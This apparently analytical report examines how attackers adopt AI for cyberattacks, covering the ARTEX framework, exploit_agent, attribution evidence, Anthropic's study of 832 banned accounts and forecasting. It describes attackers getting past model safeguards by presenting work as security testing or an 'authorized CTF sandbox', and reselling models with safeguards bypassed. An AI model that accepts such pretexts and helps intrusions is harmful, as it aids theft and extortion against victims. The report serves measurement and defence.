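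The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers had used it since at least August, so the lag before adoption was at most two months. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to high-level access in under three hours. The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. It agrees with Google that the tool is noisy, but warns that defenders have little time to respond to the alerts the tool triggers.

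The attackers stole personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX, and stealing about 8.2 million records.

Some of the larger figures are less certain. In October, attackers used ARTEX after compromising a cloud backup service from the software company ConnectWise. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this gave them access to the systems of more than 2,250 customers, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes only attempted sign-ins at that number of customers. According to iAfrica, Huntress identified at least 162 customers, or about 7%, that the attackers compromised. Accounts of the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda differ even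 more. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, while iAfrica reports attacks on more than 200 organisations, with at least nine compromised. Both cite the security company CrowdStrike.

The FBI also says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations. That would be a large human uplift, but attacks by espionage groups can't test the claim, because those groups could already run such operations. A better test would be to find out what the seven South Korean suspects could do before they had the tool.

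Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but others had already copied it. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, and well-secured copies wouldn't appear in the count.

### From a 2024 experiment to exploit_agent

Attackers took much longer to adopt the technique itself. In April 2024, Fang and colleagues published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, which tested an agent on 15 one-day vulnerabilities, flaws that have been disclosed but that many owners haven't yet fixed. The flaws were in real software running on test systems. With GPT-4 and the published description of each flaw, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one.

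| | Fang and colleagues' agent | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published April 2024 | Reported November 2026, from activity "in the past quarter" |
| Starting point | A written description of the flaw | The software's code before and after a fix |
| What it did | Exploited the flaw | Identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it |
| Targets | Copies of vulnerable software in a laboratory | Apparently live websites |
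| Known success rate | 13 of 15 | None published |

If Google's "past quarter" means July to September 2026, the lag was 27 to 30 months. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) takes it to mean the three months before the report, which would allow a lag of up to 31 months. The start date is firm, but the end date is only when the activity was first seen. Attackers could have been doing this unnoticed for some time before then, which would make the lag shorter.

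The two systems also did different jobs. The 2024 agent nearly always failed when it had to find the flaw itself, although Fang and colleagues didn't give it a fix to work from. The lag would be shorter if measured from the first public demonstration of an agent working from a fix.

The lag also depends on whether we count attacks that a person approved. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign, in which a person only reviewed the exploits Claude had written, 17 months after the experiment. The longer lag, for attacks without human approval, measures how long attackers took to remove the last few minutes of human work, which may matter less than the hours Claude had already saved.

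Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes another attacker, whose agent used a DeepSeek model to look for weaknesses, download published exploits and try them on targets. The agent therefore didn't have to do the hardest part, writing the exploits. It also started a file server in its own home directory, which let the researchers see its logs and tools. Such mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed when no person supervises the agent.

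### What shortens the lag

Attackers adopted ARTEX within two months of its release, which came 27 months after the experiment by Fang and colleagues. That gap doesn't show that criminals were waiting for someone to package the technique, because HexStrike was available in 2025 and GTG-1002 built its own framework that year.

The wait for better and cheaper models probably explains more of the delay. In 2024, every model tested except GPT-4, including the open-weight ones, failed on all 15 flaws. An attacker who wanted to copy the experiment therefore needed an OpenAI account, which OpenAI could close. By autumn 2026, the most common models on attackers' copies of ARTEX were from DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low cost, and lack of visible safeguards when attackers present the work as security testing.

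The strongest model's score was therefore not the most useful one for predicting these attacks. Analysts trying to predict what criminals will do next year might learn more from testing the cheap models that criminals already use. A leading model's score mainly helps predict what cheap models will be able to do later.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trail the leading models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, leading models can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. The gap may be wider in practice, because an open-weight model that matches an older leading model on tests could be less reliable on live networks, and the most capable open-weight models need expensive hardware.

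Public frameworks reduce the advantage of attackers who can build their own. Anthropic expects the software around a model to increasingly distinguish dangerous attackers from others, and gives GTG-1002 as an example because the group used no more techniques than medium-risk attackers did. That seems right for 2025, but if a framework as good as GTG-1002's is free to download, having one no longer distinguishes spy agencies from criminal gangs.

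### What lengthens the lag

Safeguards can delay an attacker who depends on one developer's models. Google reports that a Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week, but that Gemini refused to help it build prohibited tools. Google then disabled the group's accounts. Such a group can switch to another model, so a safeguard delays it at most until a model without one is good enough for its purposes. The delay isn't guaranteed, since iAfrica reports that the attacker behind the South Korean bank thefts combined ARTEX with Claude Code, which has safeguards.

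Cost is the other obstacle. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* reports that in September, Google called the price of the best models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers. A full run on one of AISI's simulated networks costs only about $85, but at that rate, attempting the same against 10,000 organisations would cost $850,000.

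Some attackers break into a company's cloud account and run AI models on it, leaving the company with the bill. Google calls this LLMjacking. Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total. In one case, hijacked computers made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before the victim cut off access.

Thieves also resell what they steal. Underground shops offer leading models, and versions with their safeguards bypassed, for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. At these prices, the 100 million tokens of a full attempt on AISI's ranges would cost between $10 and $2,500. An honest customer would pay $85, so buyers at the high end are presumably paying for anonymity or for a model that doesn't refuse. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that one shop charges five times as much once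 a request exceeds 100,000 tokens, which would make long agent sessions especially expensive.

The Vanguard USA reports that between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoy servers recorded ARTEX agents searching for the keys that give access to AI models. The thieves used keys they had already stolen to pay for these agents. Cost may therefore no longer be a barrier for this group, although the group must keep replacing keys as their owners cancel them.

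### Putting a date on a forecast

The lags vary too widely for an average to be meaningful: 28 days for EternalBlue, up to two months for ARTEX, more than two years for agents that exploit known flaws by themselves, and about eight years for Cobalt Strike to become standard in ransomware. The short lags apply to finished tools that attackers could download and use at once, while a benchmark usually shows that a technique is possible before anyone has made such a tool.

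A forecaster could instead add up the separate delays. If a leading model passes a test today, an open-weight model might match it in four to seven months. Attackers might start using that model within another two months if suitable frameworks already exist. The total, about four to nine months, is far less than the 27 to 31 months in the worked case, because in 2024 cheap models couldn't do the job and no frameworks were ready to run them. The shorter estimate applies only to attackers who want the skill, and those whose old methods still make money may take much longer.

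Google's forecast can be checked between mid-February and mid-May 2027, three to six months after its November report. That period overlaps with the months in which an open-weight model should match GPT-6 Astra's cyber scores if the gap stays the same. For the check to be fair, Google would need to say beforehand what counts as a sophisticated, fully autonomous attack. Otherwise, observers could disagree about whether another system like exploit_agent confirms the forecast if a person chose its targets.

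## How anyone knows that AI was used in an attack

Checking Google's forecast, or comparing any test score with real attacks, requires knowing whether an attacker used AI and what the AI did. Victims, AI companies and attackers each hold part of the evidence, and nobody routinely puts it together.

### Who sees what

Suppose an intruder logs in to a courier firm with a stolen password, runs an ordinary scanning program and copies the customer database. The firm's incident responders can find traces of each step, but they usually can't tell whether a person or an AI agent gave the commands. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Tim Mitchell of Sophos says the group behind the GTG-1002 campaign apparently kept existing tools and had an agent run them in place of a person. If so, the tools would have left much the same traces as if a person had run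 them.

The AI company sees the prompts and, when the attacker uses an agent, the results that the agent sends back to the model. It rarely learns whether the victim paid, what the recovery cost or what the attacker did with other software. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, neither the victim nor any AI company sees the prompts.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports, lists 289 attacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or may have done so. Only 119 entries name the model, so an analyst can't match the other 170 to a test score. Only 57 entries have reports from two or more independent publishers. The yearly count rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 by mid-November 2026, but the site counts reports rather than attacks, so some of the rise may come from companies looking harder. The list also includes scams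 with cloned voices and faked video calls, which hacking tests don't measure.

Governments often depend on the same reports. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, took the example attacks in its *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) from industry reporting.

### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' logs | What the attacker asked for and what the model did | Cover one company's models and seldom show the effect on the victim |
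| Attackers' exposed servers | How a particular group used AI | Come only from attackers who made a mistake |
| Model calls inside malware | That the program consults a model, and often which one | Miss any AI help the attacker had before the attack |
| Speed of activity | That software did much of the work | Ordinary automation is fast too |
| Style of code | That a model probably wrote it | Doesn't show who had the idea, and attackers can edit it |

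Prompt logs are the most detailed evidence of what attackers want. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google thinks this would have been impractical without AI, but the prompts don't show whether any of the exploits worked on a victim.

Attackers also disguise their purpose. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes Zerofot, an operation that searched the internet for exposed passwords and access keys. It collected 2,975 working keys between 5 April and 23 May 2026. Its operator told OpenAI's Codex that the work was for "an authorized CTF sandbox", so an AI company that believed him or her would have recorded a real theft as practice for a hacking contest.

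An attacker's exposed server can reveal both what the AI did and whom the attackers targeted. The security company Gambit found one belonging to Aur0ra, a new ransomware gang. It contained 28 chat sessions between the gang and an agent in the coding assistant Cursor. Business Standard's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI* reports that the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that Reuters used the chats to identify six of the victims. This is a rare case in which an analyst can link identified victims to a model with a known benchmark score (76.5% on Cybench in ten attempts).

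Even so, Reuters couldn't establish how much the agent contributed to the break-ins, or whether each one led to data theft and extortion. Gambit's Eyal Sela said the agent "probably" made the gang 30% to 50% faster. That is an expert's guess, since the chats don't show the gang doing the same work without AI.

Other researchers have watched attackers at work. Mehr News' *هوش مصنوعی یک تنه بیش از ۱۰۰ شرکت را هک کرد*, relaying a Reuters report, says that Snorre Fagerland searched for unintentionally exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source agent platform, and from 2 October 2026 found about a dozen malicious uses. His report didn't mention the victims of one Chinese-speaking hacker, so Reuters separately identified what kind of organisations they were.

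Attackers who secure their servers are missing from this evidence. Unit 42 found that an unsupervised agent can expose a server by itself, so the sample may also lean towards attackers who rely heavily on AI. The exploit_agent system that Google reported in November also came from an exposed server.

Malware that calls a model gives firmer proof that AI was used. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends a description of the phone's screen to gemini-2.5-flash-lite, one of Google's smaller models, and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. The code therefore shows which model is used and what it is used for. Because the model is used to operate the phone's menus, a score on hacking puzzles would be a poor guide to how useful it was.

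Speed by itself is much weaker evidence. In one case Mandiant investigated, an attacker stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. Mandiant also had the instructions for the attacker's AI agents, because the attacker had set up the agents in a victim's cloud account. Without those instructions, investigators would have had more trouble telling the agents from ordinary scripts.

Code and text can contain more specific signs. Google found comments throughout the malware CANFAIL explaining that certain blocks of code did nothing, probably because the attacker had asked a model for harmless-looking filler. Another program, LONGSTREAM, checked the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. In the *AI Hacking Incidents* list, 110 of the 289 entries are based on a security firm's or agency's inference from traces like these.

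Some signs of AI use appear because the AI works badly. A suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, during intrusions into six organisations in June 2026. Gambit found that AI-assisted activity had left descriptions and labels on victims' systems that could expose the attack. At an Australian energy utility, Claude uploaded an edited firewall configuration, after which the firewall became unreachable. Sonnet 4.6 was one of the two models that had solved RAND's challenges almost unaided, so a model that does very well on a test can still make a conspicuous mistake in a live network. A more careful attacker using the same model might leave no signs that responders could recognise.

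### Google's zero-day case

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems, but an attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the campaign before it began.

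Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, so it had to judge from the script. The code had many explanatory comments like those in teaching material, detailed help menus, textbook formatting and an invented CVSS score, which rates how severe a flaw is. An undisclosed flaw has no official score, and a criminal has little reason to make one up for a private tool, but language models often add plausible false details. Google said it had "high confidence" that the attacker had used a model to help both find the flaw and write the exploit.

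These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that it found the flaw. A hacker who found the flaw by hand and then asked a chatbot to write the script could have got the same comments and false score.

Suppose out of 100 criminal exploits, AI finds the flaw and writes the script for 10, a person finds the flaw and AI writes the script for 60, and people do everything for the other 30. If every AI-written script has a recognisable style, 70 exploits will look AI-written, but AI will have found the flaw for only 10 of them (14%).

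Google also had a reason to think AI found the flaw. The developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the rule requiring a second check. Conventional scanning programs tend to miss such logic errors because they look mainly for crashes and unsafe handling of data, while language models are increasingly good at spotting them. If errors like this were three times as common among flaws AI finds as among those people find, the 14% in the example would rise to a third. The published evidence supports "high confidence" that AI was involved better than it supports any particular account of what the AI did, though Google may have had further evidence that it didn't publish.

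The case provides even less evidence about uplift. To measure it, investigators would need to know whether these criminals could have found or bought a similar exploit without AI, and how long that would have taken. They would also need to know how many organisations the criminals could have broken into with the exploit, given that it required a working password. Google didn't identify the model, so nobody can compare the case with the model's benchmark scores.

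The method will also miss careful attackers. As Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* points out, the script still had obvious signs of how it was made. The attackers could have deleted the comments and the false score in a few minutes. If attackers start doing so routinely, investigators could attribute fewer exploits to AI even as the number made with AI rises.

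### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

The largest published set of cases comes from AI company logs. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts, covering the year to March 2026. They included an account only if Anthropic's automated safeguards or investigators noticed it, the company banned it, and the records had enough detail to identify the attacker's techniques. They summarised each account's activity and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques.

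This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, or broad aims. Developing tools was the most common technique, followed by disguising files or code (64.7% of accounts), collecting data from a computer (55.9%) and disabling defences (54.9%). Few accounts used Claude to move between machines inside a network. Anthropic may have banned attackers before they reached that step, or they may have preferred ordinary tools for it. The counts don't show what happened to victims, because someone who asks for a program that disables antivirus software may never run it.

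The number of techniques attackers used hardly distinguished the skilled from the unskilled in Anthropic's study, although security teams have often treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of skill. The least skilled used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's summary. Anthropic attributes this to AI's ability to do technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. A beginner who asks for a program that steals passwords, hides from antivirus software and sends the results to a server has used several techniques in one request.

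The number of techniques was also a weak predictor of Anthropic's risk score, which combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The correlation was 0.27, so technique counts accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30. A count doesn't measure how well an attacker carries out each technique or whether the attacker can combine the techniques into a working attack.

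Skilled and unskilled attackers may look similar partly because of how Anthropic chose the accounts. It required detailed records, which probably excluded many beginners who asked a few questions and gave up. Those beginners would have used few techniques, so including them might have widened the gap between 16 and 20 techniques. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation, but they have no comparable data on attackers from that time.

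Using Claude to move between machines was the strongest marker of a high risk score. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But Anthropic's scoring gives this activity one of the highest weights, so the higher average is partly a result of the scoring method.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic became better at finding serious attackers, the share would rise even with no change in attackers' behavior.

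The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), notes that sophisticated attackers may avoid Claude because Anthropic monitors it, and concludes that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do. That seems right. For attackers in general, the data could instead overstate what they do, because investigators are more likely to pursue and document serious cases than trivial ones.

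The other missing group is similar attackers who worked without AI. No sample of banned accounts can include them, and they may be disappearing. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's John Hultquist says that all attackers can now be assumed to use AI "in some capacity" and that their operations have benefited. If all attackers do use AI, researchers can no longer test whether it helps them by comparing users with non-users.

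### Linking AI use to incidents

Mishcon de Reya takes Anthropic's findings and Verizon's data on the rise in break-ins through software flaws together as a sign of a more capable threat. Nobody has shown that the same attackers are behind both trends. Investigators would have to match individual accounts to individual break-ins to find out.

Aguirre and colleagues at RAND recommend that AI companies and threat-intelligence teams build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. An AI company might record the server addresses and malware fingerprints it found in a banned account, and incident responders might add those they found on a victim's systems. A match would connect the model and its test scores to the damage. The participants would have to protect victims' identities and avoid telling attackers which traces exposed them. Aguirre and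 colleagues also want governments to require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide.

Several efforts in 2026 cover part of this:

- The White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July. According to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, companies and government engineers use it to confirm software flaws, decide which are urgent and fix them without duplicating work. Its announced purpose doesn't include connecting AI misuse to attacks.
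- Anthropic gave Verizon an analysis of 11 months of its data for the 2026 breach report. This put the two kinds of evidence in one publication, but Anthropic doesn't describe any matching of accounts to breaches.
- Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to extend the ATT&CK catalogue, which has no entries for an agent that directs a whole attack or changes its plan without a person. New entries would help responders describe AI use in the same terms, once they had found it.

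No public scheme of the kind RAND recommends seems to have started. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) found no widely accepted framework even for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities or tracking how they change.

A database would also need rules for disputed cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) classifies a reported theft with Claude's help as real harm, although the Mexican authorities denied it. The OECD's explanation for this classification is AI-generated. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, its own incident data is subject to sampling bias because reporting is voluntary, and a voluntary database of cyberattacks would have the same problem.

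Incident-report forms could reduce that bias because every victim who has to file one would answer the same questions. No standard form seems to include questions about AI yet. A useful one would record which model the attacker used, at which step, and what the evidence was. It would also need separate answers for "we looked and found no sign of AI" and "nobody looked", so that analysts don't count both as attacks without AI. Lawyers writing in Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) already advise companies to preserve AI-related evidence. Slides published by NIST, the American standards agency, warn against deadlines that leave too little time for thorough analysis. Responders may find signs of AI only weeks into an investigation, so a form could let them amend their first answer.

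With enough reports, researchers could compare attacks with and without AI, matching them on the attacker's skill, the victim's size and defences, the method of entry and the date. Even then, missed AI use would distort the result. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attacks use AI and 30% of those succeed, compared with 20% of the other 400. If responders recognise AI in only 150 of the 600, the remaining 450 are counted as attacks without AI, which raises that group's success rate to about 25%. The measured benefit of AI falls from ten percentage points to about five. The error could be larger if responders mostly recognise AI in attacks that go wrong, because they would then miss more of the successful ones.

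If nearly every attacker already uses AI, researchers could compare heavy users with light ones, or follow one group over time. For instance, when an AI company bans a group's accounts, investigators could check whether the group's attacks become slower or less frequent in the following weeks. A clear change would suggest that the model had been helping. If nothing changed, the model might not have helped much, or the group might have immediately switched to another one.

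## What the absence of an AI-enabled cyber catastrophe shows

Investigators often can't tell what AI did in an ordinary attack, but a disaster would be harder to overlook. Sceptics can therefore argue that experts' warnings about AI-enabled attacks were wrong. The warnings go back years and models' scores on hacking tests have soared, yet nobody has traced a disaster on the scale of NotPetya to AI. *AI and Cyber*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares fears about AI with earlier fears of cyberwar, which it considers exaggerated.

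### Whether one has already happened

NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage. A catastrophe on that scale could be defined as one attack or campaign that does at least that much damage, or that shuts down essential services in several countries for days. It would be AI-enabled if it would probably have failed, or done far less damage, without AI. As of early December 2026, no publicly reported attack seems to have met this definition, but one came fairly close to the threshold for financial damage.

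On 29 October, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion and lost roughly $3.5 billion. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes how they posed as company executives and got an employee to download an infected coding assignment. From his computer, they used Binance's internal AI tool to take control of two engineers' devices, one of which had permission to deploy software. The AI tool belonged to Binance, so the theft is little evidence of how well the attackers' own models could hack. The attackers might also have reached the engineers' devices without the tool.

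Attacks on supermarket freezers reached more places but did much less damage. The first wave, in October, hit about 350 to 700 stores in France, according to Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks*. A second, in November, spoiled food in at least six countries. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) puts the cost in the millions and reports that experts saw no evidence that the attackers used AI. The attackers exploited old software, weak passwords and controllers open to anyone on the internet.

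Later in November, faults disrupted Microsoft's email and JPMorgan Chase's banking, and a network failure grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The companies and authorities found no evidence of an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026) reports that US officials blamed a rush to update software. But Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with AI, and Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that officials had publicly tied only one outage, at the National Security Agency, to fixing a flaw discovered with AI.

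The sceptics' premise therefore holds, but only under some definitions of catastrophe. If $5 billion in stolen assets qualified, the argument would depend on how much the AI tool contributed to the Binance theft.

### How much a quiet year proves

A year without a catastrophe counts against the warnings only if they made a catastrophe likely. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views, one that the warnings are right and one that the sceptics are. If *w* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe on the first view and *s* the chance on the second, then after *n* quiet years:

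**Probability that the warnings are right = (1 − w)ⁿ ÷ [(1 − w)ⁿ + (1 − s)ⁿ]**

The table assumes that sceptics put the yearly chance at 2%.

| Yearly chance according to the warnings | After 1 quiet year | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 44% | 30% |
| 60% | 29% | 6% | Less than 0.1% |

Ten years without a catastrophe would count against a warning of a 10% annual risk about as much as one such year would count against a warning of a 60% annual risk. A single catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, raising the probability that the 10% warning is correct from 50% to 83%.

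Years in which attackers had no capable agents should hardly count as evidence about the risk. The FBI traced attackers' use of the agent framework ARTEX to August 2026. If the danger began then, the warning of a 10% annual risk implies only about a 3.5% chance of a catastrophe by early December. Going those months without one lowers the probability that the warning is right from 50% to 49%.

Even a large effect of AI could take years to show. If attacks like NotPetya happened about once a decade without AI, and AI doubled their frequency, roughly four years in five would still pass without one.

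### What forecasters predicted

*Preparing for Threats to Come* (Greenberg, 2025) summarises the expectations for the coming year that Google published on 4 November 2025. Google gave no probabilities and didn't predict a catastrophe, so a year without one doesn't count against its expectations.

Google expected AI use to become the norm among attackers. Its own analysts later concluded that this had happened, but Google hadn't said what share of attacks would count as the norm. It also expected a significant rise in targeted attacks on companies' AI systems. By September 2026, it had confirmed attacks on only a handful of flaws in AI-related software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). That count would miss attacks that trick an AI system without using a software flaw, so it doesn't show whether the forecast was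 right.

Google also predicted that extortion would grow and remain the most financially disruptive kind of cybercrime. Extortion did grow, but it may not have remained the most disruptive, because the Binance thieves took $6.3 billion without demanding a ransom. Google expected North Korea to keep stealing money for its government, and the FBI has linked North Korea to the Binance theft, which North Korea denies. Several of these forecasts said only that an existing trend would continue, so they are weak evidence that forecasters can predict what AI will change.

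Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much bolder forecast in September 2026. According to Wilson, he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet in six to 12 months. That means March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Agents might also have this ability without anyone using it, so the absence of such an attack in 2027 wouldn't prove him wrong. But if the best agents clearly failed a realistic test, that would be good evidence against him.

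### Why there may have been no catastrophe

If the warnings are right, adoption lag may explain why no catastrophe has happened yet, since many attackers have had ready-made agents for only a few months. In that case, small attacks should increase first, and larger ones should follow as attackers gain experience. If attackers used cheap, capable agents for several years without doing more damage, adoption lag would no longer be a good explanation.

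Safeguards could produce a similar delay, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their most capable hacking models. The two explanations should become easier to tell apart once an open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra. Damage should rise soon after attackers can download that model if safeguards were the main obstacle, and later if attackers still need time to build tools and change their methods.

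Defenders may also have prevented disastrous attacks. In August, American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, according to Wilson. In October, organisations rushed to install the fixes, and some governments took websites offline. An attacker who had found the flaws first could have threatened much of the web at once. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists such "common mode failures" among the features of the internet it reviews.

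If defenders' gains explain the absence of a catastrophe, defenders should be finding more of the serious flaws before attackers do, and organisations should be fixing them before anyone exploits them. But publishing a flaw also helps attackers. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that one group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week.

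Most criminals have little reason to cause a catastrophe, because a victim whose business has stopped working may be unable to pay. They also have little reason to use their most advanced methods when simpler ones work. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm, told Wilson that attackers won't spend money on zero-days if phishing gets them in for free. States have the skill to cause a catastrophe but fear retaliation. Former NSA director Paul Nakasone notes in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that Chinese hackers have accessed critical American systems but that governments know the risks of attacking the United States directly.

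If motives are the main limit, theft and extortion should grow while destructive attacks stay rare. The freezer attacks are some evidence against this, since analysts think they were meant to show how easily hackers could hit the food supply. A war between states with capable hackers would be a harsher test, because fear of retaliation would restrain the states less.

The last explanation is luck. TechRadar's *We are too busy currently* describes AI-powered breaches of American intelligence agencies and of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The first didn't reach the CIA's most critical information, and the second doesn't appear to have compromised personal data. The mass attack that Google says it disrupted in May could have been another near miss. Frequent near misses would suggest luck if they ended well for reasons unrelated to each other, but effective defence if the same measure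 stopped most of them.

### More flaws exploited in 2026

Long before a catastrophe, AI should change how many flaws attackers use and how quickly they use them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares 2025 with the first eight months of 2026. Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine give these figures:

| Flaws exploited in real attacks | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
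|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 127, or 10.5 a month | 141, or about 18 a month |
| Zero-days | About 8 a month | About 11 a month |
| Flaws that Google rates as high-risk | 28, or 2.3 a month | 75, or 9.4 a month |

The zero-day average depends heavily on August, when Google counted 22. Without that month, the average would be about nine, barely above the 2025 figure. Zero-days come in clusters, which makes a month like August more likely. If they turned up independently at a steady eight a month, a month with 22 would come about once in 30,000 months. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Google's warning that attackers' campaigns and software makers' disclosure schedules can easily move the monthly counts.

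A longer record suggests the rise is more than one unusual month. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 in *Look What You Made Us Patch*. At 11 a month, the total for 2026 would be about 132.

Most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. Excluding zero-days, the total rose from about 2.5 a month in 2025 to seven a month in 2026. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a fix and to turn published details into exploits (Greig 2026, *Google*). The exploit_agent system later automated this kind of work.

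Better detection could account for some of the increase in zero-days. Suppose attackers use 16 a month and defenders notice eight. If AI helps defenders notice 11, the count rises by more than a third even though attackers have changed nothing. Detection alone couldn't raise the count to 22, because attackers use only 16.

Defenders' use of AI may also have increased the number of publicly disclosed flaws that attackers could use. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. If that share stays constant, the increase in disclosures could explain the growth in attacks on public flaws. A rising share would suggest that attackers had become better at using what defenders publish. Google calls the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

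The counts also miss zero-days that attackers keep secret. Hutchins suspects that the most capable states are stockpiling them. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam thought widespread secret discovery with AI was less likely, because so many researchers are looking for zero-days. He found it more likely that AI wasn't yet good enough to find important ones on a large scale. The PHP discovery, which became public three weeks after his comments, weakens that explanation.

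### More extortion, but less clearly more damage

Orange Cyberdefense, part of a French telecoms group, has counted extortion attacks since before ChatGPT. Wilson reports that the annual total rose from about 1,500 in 2020 to 7,100 in 2025, an average increase of 36% a year. Orange counted 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, the year's total would be about 10,000, or 41% more than in 2025. That is only slightly faster than the average growth since 2020, so there was little sign up to September that AI had changed the trend. Orange found that AI hadn't run any of the 2026 attacks by itself, though some of the attackers may have used AI tools.

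October looked worse. Most of the 16 technology, insurance and incident-response firms surveyed by Reuters reported sharp increases in breaches, many of them between 30% and 100%. *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), in The Business Times, reports that incidents rose by 72% at Kroll, 60% at LevelBlue, 41% at Rapid7 and 27% at Booz Allen compared with October 2025. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase.

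If incidents normally grow about as fast as Orange's extortion count, Rapid7's and Booz Allen's figures are close to the existing trend, while Kroll's and LevelBlue's are well above it. Some firms may also have counted the same victims, since those Sygnia turned away on 29 October probably called its competitors. The alarm over PHP could have led more organisations to look for intruders and find break-ins they would otherwise have missed. The firms also benefit when customers worry, because they sell help with attacks.

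Rapid7 also reported that the number of severe incidents had stayed flat while lower-level intrusions rose. This is what one would expect if AI mainly helped attackers break into more places, and something else limited the damage. One possible limit is how many victims a gang can negotiate with. Sygnia's chief executive said that when an American company agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was "too busy currently" and would return when it had capacity, though this is only one anecdote.

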